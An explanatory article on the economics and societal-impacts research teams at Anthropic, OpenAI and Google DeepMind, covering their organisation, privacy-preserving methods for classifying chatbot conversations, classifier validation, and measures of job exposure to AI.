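# Research teams inside AI companies that study the economic and social effects of AI

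## The teams and where they sit in their companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ economists, social scientists and philosophers to study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work, users and society. All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their best-known products run on language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, then trained further to answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks for a user. Anthropic's models are called Claude, OpenAI's run the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. All three companies expect to see artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks, though Anthropic tends to call it "powerful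 AI". Some of their researchers study the economy that might follow.

Researchers at AI companies have a large advantage over university researchers because their employers hold usage data, the records of what people ask an AI system and how it answers. An outside economist can survey workers or count job advertisements, but cannot look up what millions of people asked ChatGPT last month unless OpenAI helps. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, a post about how its economists choose their projects, compares their position favourably with that of an economist during the Industrial Revolution, who had nothing like their real-time data. Deep Ganguli, who founded Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, told Hayden Field of The Verge that he preferred the company to Stanford University for a similar reason. *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) reports that Ganguli recruited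 two researchers who were weighing offers from MIT by pointing out that his team was already doing what they planned to do in graduate school.

Universities have also been slow to take up the subject. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issues the main series of economics working papers in the United States, still published more papers on covid than on AI in 2024, according to *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The article says AI companies pay $300,000 a year or more even for fairly junior posts, and lists better data and access to policymakers among the other attractions.

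These companies sell the product their researchers study. Ganguli described his job to Field as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicise. But a company can also have commercial reasons to pay for such work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Field in March 2026 that this kind of research helps businesses trust the company, and that people buy from companies they trust (*Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*). So it matters who leads each team, how large it is and which part of the company it belongs to.

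| Company | Team | Began | Leader | Size and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Societal Impacts | about 2021 | Deep Ganguli | 9 people in December 2025; in the Anthropic Institute since March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Economics | by mid-2025 | Peter McCrory | in the Anthropic Institute since March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute | March 2026 | Jack Clark | about 30 people at launch |
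| OpenAI | Economic Research | under a chief economist since October 2024 | Ronnie Chatterji | "small", in the team's own words; reporting line unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Ethics & Society | 2017 | Verity Harding and Sean Legassick | forerunner of later ethics research |
| Google DeepMind | AGI economics | by June 2026 | Alex Imas | size and reporting line unclear |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind Institute | September 2026 | Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis | a publishing platform for staff and outside writers |

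### Anthropic

Ganguli was research director at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI in May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. He told Field that the paper convinced him he should not watch from outside. Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, hired him at Anthropic and gave him the very broad job of making sure that AI "interacts positively with people". For a while, Ganguli was the only member of the Societal Impacts team.

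Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before Anthropic launched Claude. The work then was testing models before release and trying to anticipate how people would use them. Durmus's first paper at the company was about chatbots whose opinions don't represent the range of views around the world. Later in 2023 the team, by then three people, and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans deliberate over rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared the results with its own rules and made some changes. Saffron Huang, who had co-founded the nonprofit, moved to Anthropic the following year.

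After Claude launched, thousands and then millions of people began using it, and the team had no way to see what they were using it for. To find out, the researchers built a tool now called Anthropic Insights (Clio until 2026), which has a model classify conversations and shows researchers only grouped results. Much of the team's research since then has relied on it. Other parts of Anthropic, including the staff who look for misuse, also began using it to help run the product.

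By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli, who had the most direct contact with the executives, met Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, every month but did not talk regularly with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Senior management rarely assigned the team's projects and did not always know what they were. Amodei once messaged Ganguli to suggest a study of AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing one. That study became the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025 as a regular report on how people use Claude across occupations and places.

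Ganguli told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the leadership. Anthropic's public-relations staff stayed with Field throughout the office visit, which is some reason to discount such remarks. The team's complaints are perhaps more informative. Most members mentioned a lack of time and resources, and most wanted the company to make more use of their findings in its models and products. In its current description of the team, Anthropic prominently promises that findings will feed into changes to Claude's behaviour and into new tests. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic doesn't say there how often a finding has led to a change.

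Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studied economics before the subject had its own staff. By June 2025, the company already had an in-house group of economic experts to run a new grant programme (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*). Peter McCrory is now the company's chief economist. Besides the Index, the economics team's recent work includes a measure of which physical job tasks robots can do and a miniature market in which copies of Claude traded on people's behalf (Anthropic, *Economics*).

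McCrory also wants the team to have some influence on the company's decisions. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, he said that Anthropic was exploring whether it could steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them, but that he did not know whether this was possible. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) describes this as part of a wider effort by his team to weigh the downsides of Anthropic's decisions for the public against the company's commercial interests. This work is closer to internal advice than to academic research, and the team needs access to the people who make the decisions.

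The two teams became part of the Anthropic Institute when it launched on 11 March 2026, the date given in eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. According to Anthropic's announcement, the institute merges and expands three groups: Societal Impacts, Economic Research (the Economics team's name at the time) and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do. The institute's research areas range from jobs to how humans stay involved when AI systems improve themselves. It is an internal think tank staffed by Anthropic employees. In the announcement, Anthropic presents this as the point of the arrangement, since only the builders of frontier systems have certain information.

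About 30 people worked at the institute at the start, according to Field, and Clark expected the number to double every year. The figure includes the Frontier Red Team, so fewer than 30 were studying economic and social effects. Research on large models takes a lot of computing power, and the institute has no fixed share of Anthropic's. Clark said that, outside the training of new frontier models, the company allocates computing power week by week according to what seems most important. He said he did not foresee conflicts, although Anthropic's products need the same machines.

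Several of the founding hires came from competitors. Matt Botvinick, who leads work on AI and the rule of law, was previously a senior director of research at Google DeepMind. Zoë Hitzig studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Field reports that she left after OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. At Anthropic, she connects the economists' work with the training of models. Anton Korinek joined the economists on leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI that is much more capable could change economic activity itself. By September 2026 his title was head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

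The reorganisation also put research and lobbying under different heads. Clark had run public policy at Anthropic for more than five years. When he became head of public benefit, he handed that department, which argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls and infrastructure, to Sarah Heck. The separation is weaker in practice, because Clark, who leads the institute, is a co-founder and was the company's chief advocate until that week. The timing also attracted comment, because Anthropic had sued the US government days earlier over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Clark told Field that the institute had been in preparation for some time and that the dispute had not directly changed its research plans.

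### OpenAI

OpenAI's economists began among its policy researchers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, later led AGI Readiness, a team focused on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team included a small economic research group. Brundage left in October 2024 and announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team and spreading its staff across the company. Fortune (2024) reported that the economists would move under Ronnie Chatterji.

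OpenAI (2024) had named Chatterji, a professor at Duke University, as its first chief economist on 22 October, in the same week. His job was to lead research into AI's economic effects and to help ensure that the benefits are widely spread. The second part is as much a goal to promote as a question to investigate. In an interview with iCapital, an investment platform, Chatterji said he started by asking former chief economists in other industries how they had made themselves useful. His interviewer credited him with building a team from scratch, but Brundage's account suggests that Chatterji inherited the beginnings of one.

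It is harder to tell where the team sits at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI filed the announcement of Chatterji's appointment under Global Affairs, its name for policy and government relations, which suggests that the team sits close to the policy staff. An undated OpenAI job posting, *Economist*, lists the role under Finance. Web page headings are weak evidence of who reports to whom, and the posting names no manager, so it is uncertain which executive oversaw the economists in late 2026.

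In one job notice, OpenAI asks applicants for a junior economist post for a doctorate, skill in separating cause from correlation, and results that policy and product staff can apply. Another notice, *Senior Economist*, describes the team as the organisation's hub for "understanding and communicating" the economic implications of AI, with the aim of shaping both internal strategy and the worldwide debate. Informing a company's strategy can conflict with speaking for it in public. Tom Cunningham, a member of the team who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, came to see such a conflict and left in September 2025 over limits on publishing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

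Chatterji set out the team's programme at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, which the Portuguese newspaper ECO covered in *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026). One strand is jobs and growth. Another is how businesses adopt AI, which he regards, more than consumer use, as the real source of productivity gains. The third is economics after AGI, including what happens if a model can improve itself and its abilities grow faster and faster. He conceded that the usual economic frameworks handle such questions badly. *The “How” and “Why”*, by the team's economists, adds the distribution of economic power to the third strand and describes the group as "a small team within an AI lab" that cannot answer everything. Part-time economists in residence and visiting doctoral students supplement the permanent staff.

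OpenAI has no obvious counterpart to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, and Field wrote in December 2025 that none of Anthropic's big competitors had one. Some OpenAI employees, including Hitzig, have worked on social questions. But while the company has a chief economist and an economics department, it has done nothing as visible for research on AI's other social effects.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has also run an essay series, *Intelligence Age*, on the economy and society that advanced AI might bring. In October, OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski contributed *The future of the firm*, an essay on how AI could change the structure of companies. In an opening note, they state that the views are theirs and not those of OpenAI or their colleagues. The series lets staff speculate under their own names on the company's website without committing the company to anything.

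### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the longest history in this field and the least unified organisation. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set up a unit called Ethics & Society in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, to study the moral and social questions that AI raises. Later work of this kind came from ethics and sociotechnical teams inside the laboratory. Sociotechnical research examines an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, because a model that is harmless in one setting may be harmful in another. The philosopher Iason Gabriel and the researcher Laura Weidinger have been among the best-known contributors. Field's remark about competitors therefore fits Google DeepMind less well than OpenAI, although Google DeepMind's research has relied more on conceptual argument and test design than on records of what users do.

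Google DeepMind added economics later. By June 2026 it had hired Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, as director of AGI economics. Exame cited his appointment, among several others, as a sign that AI companies were drawing economists out of universities. His title reflects a different emphasis from that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's economists, who spend much of their effort measuring how people use AI now. By Google DeepMind's own account, AGI has not quite been achieved.

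Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere. Its heads are Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who is editor-in-chief; James Manyika, a senior Google executive; and Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis had moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair in August 2026, according to the French report *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*.

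The DeepMind Institute is a different kind of body from the Anthropic Institute, despite the similar name. Anthropic put existing research teams under a new head, while the DeepMind Institute describes itself as a platform for publishing and discussing ideas about a world with AGI. It opened with five pieces of writing. The three heads wrote an introduction, and Hassabis contributed a proposal for testing frontier models that had already appeared on X. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping the reasoning of AI systems readable to humans, and Stephen Cave argued for a modest form of utopianism. The economic piece, by Julian Jacobs and Imas, assesses eleven policies for managing disruption from AI.

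According to a disclaimer on the site, the pieces are meant as conversation starters and not as Google's official view. This lets Jacobs and Imas discuss policies that Google has not endorsed. The disclaimer fits an essay by Hassabis less well, because his opinions on how governments should test frontier models are hard to separate from those of the company whose models would be tested.

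## How the companies measure use without reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, divorces and unreleased products, and they send far more messages than any staff could read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore use similar methods, in which a language model reads the conversations and researchers see only counts and short descriptions. Every statistic depends on the model's judgement, and the researchers usually can't open the conversations to check it.

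### Anthropic Insights

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives the design of Anthropic's tool and most of its prompts, the written instructions that the models receive. For example, the tool might analyze a conversation in which a woman who runs a bakery in a small town pastes her lease into Claude, names her landlord and asks for a letter objecting to a rent increase. After reading the draft, she asks Claude to make it firmer.

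An Anthropic researcher starts by drawing a random sample. For their overview of general use, Tamkin and colleagues took one million conversations from eight days in October 2024, all from the free and Pro plans, with no business customers. The sampling method affects the percentages. Drawing whole conversations gives each the same chance of selection, while drawing Claude's individual replies and then keeping one per conversation makes long conversations more likely to be included. Suppose the baker's conversation is one of 250,000 in the sample.

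The researcher also writes questions, known as facets, for Claude to answer about every conversation. A typical one is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" A small, cheap Claude model reads the whole exchange and answers in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For the baker, it might write that the user wants a firm letter to a commercial landlord about a rent increase, without naming the town, the landlord or the bakery. If the question is multiple-choice, the tool tallies the answers at this point. Ordinary software can work out some facets, such as the number of messages, without a model.

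To group open-ended answers, an embedding model first converts each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the answers into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm groups the baker's answer with others about rents and leases, including some from people who rent flats. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because a spammer could use them to estimate how much activity would escape notice.

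A larger Claude model then compares 50 random answers from inside each group with 50 from just outside to identify what sets the group apart. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The baker's group might be named "Draft letters disputing rent increases". The tool discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is necessary because one person could have hundreds of similar conversations. Claude also rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and the tool removes descriptions that score below 3.

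Finally, Claude sorts the groups under broader headings, so the rent letters might go under "Help with housing and property". The researcher sees the headings, the descriptions and a count, perhaps 640 of the 250,000 conversations, or 0.26%. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so large samples are cheap.

These protections apply to research. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees get no raw conversations from research runs, but a few authorised staff can link results from a separate safety version to individual accounts. That version skips the minimum group sizes and the privacy rating because it is meant to find people who break the rules. In one case it exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation in the network broke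 a rule (Anthropic's *Clio* (2024)).

### OpenAI's classifiers and Google's ATLAS

Anthropic derives its groups from the answers, whereas Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) fixed their categories in advance for *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and took one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and a model then applied five classifiers to the message. Because a message like "make it firmer" means little by itself, they also gave the model up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, each cut off at 5,000 characters.

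If the baker had used ChatGPT and the sample had included that last message, the first classifier would probably have marked it as work. The second sorts messages by whether the user wants information or advice (Asking), a finished piece of output (Doing) or neither (Expressing), and hers is Doing. The third assigns one of 24 topics, grouped into seven families, and would probably label her request as editing, within Writing. The fourth matches the message to one of 332 work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve. The fifth uses the user's next message to estimate whether the answer was satisfactory.

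Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with another, and a reader can see exactly what each one means. But they can't reveal a use that nobody thought of when writing the list, whereas Anthropic designed its tool to find such uses. OpenAI's percentages are shares of messages, while most of Anthropic's are shares of conversations.

To compare occupations, Chatterji and colleagues linked about 130,000 users to publicly available employment data inside a data clean room, a computing environment that returns only approved totals. Their data partner refused to release any figure based on fewer than 100 users. OpenAI has since begun regularly publishing usage statistics, called Signals, with a methodology file (OpenAI's *Data download*).

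Google DeepMind has published less research of this kind, and it did its largest study jointly with Google. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classified about 15 million interactions by occupation and task. Six of its authors, including Alex Imas and Julian Jacobs, work at Google DeepMind, but the lead authors are at Google. The sample covers two weeks in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google finds AI touches 68% of jobs*. It includes the Gemini app, Google Search's AI Mode and the API, which connects other companies' software to Gemini. The API matters because businesses that build AI into their own systems tend to use it. Chatterji and colleagues left it out, as did Tamkin and colleagues in their published results.

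### How far the classifiers agree with people

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had people check the models' labels. At Anthropic, reviewers read 200 real conversations, half of them random and half flagged by safety systems, and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% in each group didn't clearly belong. When Claude and the reviewers separately scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order.

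Tamkin and colleagues then tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. The tool put 94% under the correct heading out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. It was 84% accurate on a second set about disturbing or illegal subjects. Claude wrote these conversations from a list of topics, which probably made them tidier than real ones, so I would put more weight on the human review.

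OpenAI's check used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people would agree half the time by chance but agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Three OpenAI annotators labelled 149 messages, and Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's label for each message with the label most annotators chose.

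| Classifier | Model and most common human label | Pairs of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| User's satisfaction | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The model seems about as reliable as one more human annotator. It scores higher than the humans on the first three, but the comparison favors it because the most common of three labels is steadier than any one person's label and therefore easier to match. When Chatterji and colleagues counted the model as an additional annotator, overall agreement rose only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68 for work and from 0.60 to 0.63 for intent.

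The satisfaction classifier is much weaker. Chatterji and colleagues kept it and attributed its low score to the difficulty of inferring satisfaction from text. They also compared it with users' own ratings and found that after a thumbs-down, the classifier was about as likely to call the exchange good as bad. Any finding about which conversations go well should include this caveat.

Outside researchers have since tried similar classifiers elsewhere. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same title as OpenAI's paper, one author hand-labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. The classifier agreed well with the author on which conversations were for work, coursework or personal use, with a kappa of 0.82, but it was much less reliable at identifying Expressing. It found 78% of the conversations that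 the author considered Expressing, but the author agreed with only 35% of the Expressing labels it gave. As a result, it labelled more than twice as many conversations Expressing as the author did. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reused earlier prompts without checking them by hand again, because the original researchers had already validated them, so any weakness in the originals would carry over.

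### How a question can create its own answer

Anthropic measured its tool's accuracy on questions about the topic of a conversation. Researchers now use the tool to answer harder questions, such as whether Claude flattered the user or how the user felt. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that the original study did not validate questions of this kind and that nobody should cite the old figures as evidence that the tool answers them accurately.

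The main danger is asking a question that Claude has to answer for every conversation, even when it doesn't apply. Anthropic's example is a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude may conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because people read sitting down. If the question is what Claude did wrong, it will find a fault even in a good conversation. It might then call the baker's letter "uncredentialed legal advice", a phrase Anthropic gives as typical of the tool's exaggeration.

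The prompts for naming groups make this worse. Anthropic wrote them partly for safety work, and in them it asks Claude to slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A group of mostly ordinary conversations can therefore get a name that describes the harmful ones. Anthropic recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to pick out relevant conversations first.

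Privacy rules prevent researchers from reading the conversations behind a strange result, as social scientists normally would. A researcher who sees "uncredentialed legal advice" beside a percentage can't check whether the group includes something as ordinary as a polite letter about rent. Anthropic's own staff work around this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks and comparing the outputs. Three outside groups that used the tool in spring 2026 couldn't do the same, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

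The outside researchers practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of OpenAI's models. They could compare Claude's answers with the text and fix their questions before the single run on Claude users' conversations. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Tamkin and colleagues had already noticed that many of its users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Anthropic reports that some questions that did well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. It removed one question from the results for the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that bad wording had spoiled the descriptions.

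The question "What character does the user want the AI to play?" makes sense for a collection full of role play, but it could lead Claude to invent a character when the user is a programmer with a broken database. OpenAI's validation has the same weakness, since all 149 messages in its main check came from WildChat. The four-country study gives some reassurance about the split between work and personal use, but none about Expressing.

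Even good groups have imprecise boundaries. Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website and app span several topics. The boundaries will also differ between two runs on the same data. Anthropic advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is, and to keep the open-ended groups for describing what each category contains.

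### Why rare behaviour is so hard to count

Much of what worries people about AI is rare, and here a classifier that sounds accurate can be badly wrong. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a user handing a major life decision to Claude. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. In a sample of 250,000:

- 250 conversations really show the behaviour, and the classifier flags 225 of them.
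- 249,750 don't, and it flags about 2,498 of those by mistake.

The researcher sees about 2,723 flagged conversations and reports a rate of 1.1%, but the true rate is 0.1%. Only 8% of the flagged conversations are genuine. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the sample.

False positives also obscure trends. If the behaviour doubled to 0.2% of conversations, the measured rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. Researchers could correct for false positives if they knew the exact rate, but small validation samples can't measure it precisely enough. Even if OpenAI's annotators had found no false positives among 149 messages, the false-positive rate could still have been as high as 2%. Anthropic's research on users' disempowerment studies events about as rare as this behaviour, so it needs much stronger validation than a study of common topics.

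### How private the results are

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each step. In 5,000 conversations, Claude rated the text for privacy and found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. They tested Claude's ratings on 1,237 examples, many with invented personal details added, and the ratings were right 98% of the time. This is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but weaker evidence about someone who is trying to defeat the system.

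In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users from the descriptions it was about to publish. They identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not regard this as a breach, since many unrelated people used the software, but said it would raise the minimum group size substantially.

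In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of the tool and fed it invented medical conversations mixed with WildChat data. They showed that a hostile outsider who already knew a few facts about someone could recover that person's illness in up to 65% of cases. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, success fell to 2%, but in those cases the answer was always right. The automated privacy check missed serious leaks.

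Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely impractical, because the attacker would have to manipulate a random sample of enormous traffic without knowing when the study was happening or what its question was. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know both, and that the Imperial audit didn't consider them. The two results are compatible, because the Imperial team looked for people in one finished set of descriptions, while Annamalai and colleagues studied what an attacker could do to a future one. The practical risk looks small for most users, but Anthropic can't promise that it is zero.

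Google's researchers want a promise of that kind. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, rebuilt the process around differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. In its simplest form, the limit is:

probability of a result with your conversation ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

If ε is 0.1, including the baker's conversation can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely, however clever the attacker. Urania adds random noise when forming groups and choosing keywords, and a model then writes the descriptions from keywords that many conversations share. The protection doesn't depend on the model leaving out names, but the noise tends to hide small groups. Peter Kairouz is an author of both *CLIOPATRA* and *Urania*, so he has a stake in this argument, though the weakness he and his colleagues found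 is real. Google has since used Urania to study image requests, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

Differential privacy protects users, but it does nothing for accuracy. A badly worded question will still give a misleading answer, with noise added.

### What the records leave out

Usage data cover only the conversation. If a baker uses Claude to write a letter asking her landlord for lower rent, Anthropic can count the letter, but it can't tell whether she sent it, whether the rent came down or whether a solicitor lost a client. It also can't be sure what she intended, because Claude has only what she typed to go on. To find out what happened next, researchers need surveys, experiments or employment records.

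The data leave out everyone who doesn't use the product and many people who do. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people without an account, business customers and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. So their finding that about 10% of messages ask for tutoring or teaching leaves out most schoolchildren. People who opt out of training may also have the most sensitive things to discuss, though nobody can check this from the data.

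Each company also has data only on its own customers. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in Anthropic's data. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve a job task. Technical help on ChatGPT fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year. They suspect that programmers had moved to the API and to specialised coding agents, so the fall may not mean that programmers were losing interest in AI.

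## Exposure, automation and augmentation in the economic studies

Most of the companies' research on jobs starts from exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that researchers observe it doing. Economists calculate it by treating a job as a list of tasks and judging each one separately. A high score doesn't mean the job will disappear. If AI lets translators work twice as fast, they might take on more clients or their agency might hire half as many, but their exposure is the same either way.

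### How OpenAI scored jobs in 2023

One of the most widely used scores comes from OpenAI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database. An early version of GPT-4 rated all of them, and people rated a large share. The raters had to decide whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, without the recipient noticing or caring about the difference. They had three labels to choose from:

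- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time on its own.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but extra software built on the model could.

For a whole job, Eloundou and colleagues mostly used a score they called β:

β = share of tasks labelled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labelled E2

E2 tasks get half weight to account for the cost of building the extra software. Leaving E2 out gives a lower bound, α, and counting it in full gives an upper bound, ζ. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to the job count twice as much as supplemental ones.

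Here is the rule applied to a property manager, with a shortened task list and invented labels:

| Task | Weight | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters and notices to tenants | 2 (core) | E1 | The manager can paste in the facts and edit a draft |
| Keep rent records and prepare accounts | 2 (core) | E2 | The model needs a link to the bank records |
| Inspect buildings | 2 (core) | E0 | Somebody has to go there |
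| Negotiate with owners and contractors | 2 (core) | E0 | The result depends on trust and authority |
| Advertise empty flats | 1 (supplemental) | E1 | A chatbot can write the advertisement |
| Answer routine questions at night | 1 (supplemental) | E2 | The model needs a phone or messaging system |

The weights add up to 10. E1 tasks make up 3 of the 10 and E2 tasks another 3, so β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.45. The lower bound is 0.30 and the upper bound 0.60.

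If a rater thought that a chatbot could do the accounts without extra software, that one label would raise the manager's β to 0.55 and put the job among those with more than half of their tasks exposed. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same one of the three labels only about 66% of the time, although their average scores for whole occupations were much closer.

Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. A chatbot alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks. With extra software, the share rose to between 47% and 56%, so most of the exposure depended on products that companies still had to build. Manual work scored very low. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher, unlike in many earlier studies of automation.

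The human raters knew language models well but had little experience of most of the jobs. The method produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, because it gave little weight to how important each task is. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when companies would adopt AI, and they deliberately left open whether it would help workers or replace them.

The raters had models from the GPT-3.5 family in mind, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now, but researchers still use them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of US payrolls, bases its main employment results on the β scores that GPT-4 produced in 2023.

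### Exposure in actual use

People may not use AI for a task even if it could do it. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) therefore combined the 2023 scores with records of what people do with Claude. Their measure, observed exposure, gives more weight to automated uses. If the records showed plenty of letters to tenants and advertisements for flats but none of the property manager's other tasks, the manager's observed exposure would be at most about 0.30. It would be lower if most people worked on the drafts with Claude.

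Observed exposure is closer to what is happening in the economy, and it agrees with the US government's employment projections, while the 2023 scores alone do not. But it depends on who uses Claude. If property managers prefer ChatGPT, their job will look less exposed than it is. Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks without knowing the user's job, so a baker who asks for a letter to her landlord might be counted as doing part of a paralegal's work.

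In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, Claude users estimated what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. People who answer such a survey use AI more than their colleagues do, which probably explains part of the gap between their estimates and observed exposure.

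### The Anthropic Economic Index

For the Index's first report, in February 2025, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a model match more than four million conversations to the closest O*NET tasks. Software accounted for 37% of use and writing for about 10%. In roughly 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

The Index also separates automation, in which the user hands a task to AI outright, from augmentation, in which the two work on it together. Claude sorts each conversation into one of five patterns:

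| Pattern | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Translate this document" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude develop a plan over several drafts |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to explain a tax rule |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check finished work |

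Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. If the baker asks for a letter and then says only "make it firmer", she is probably automating. If she rewrites a paragraph herself and asks Claude to improve it, she is augmenting. The Index's best-known result depends largely on how Claude interprets follow-up messages like these.

| Data from | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Share of use in the ten commonest tasks | New in the report |
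|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 21% | First results |
| August 2025 | about 47% | 23% | Business use through the API |
| November 2025 | 52% | 24% | Measures of skill, complexity, autonomy, success and purpose |
| February 2026 | 53% | 19% | Comparison of new and experienced users |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by about 49% to 47%. Directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% since January. Peter McCrory of Anthropic told Bloomberg that the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or people had become more willing to delegate, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers*. By November, the directive share had fallen back to 32%. In *Economic primitives*, the report on the November data, Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features such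 as memory and file creation may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. It still sees a slow trend towards automation and considers the August figure a spike.

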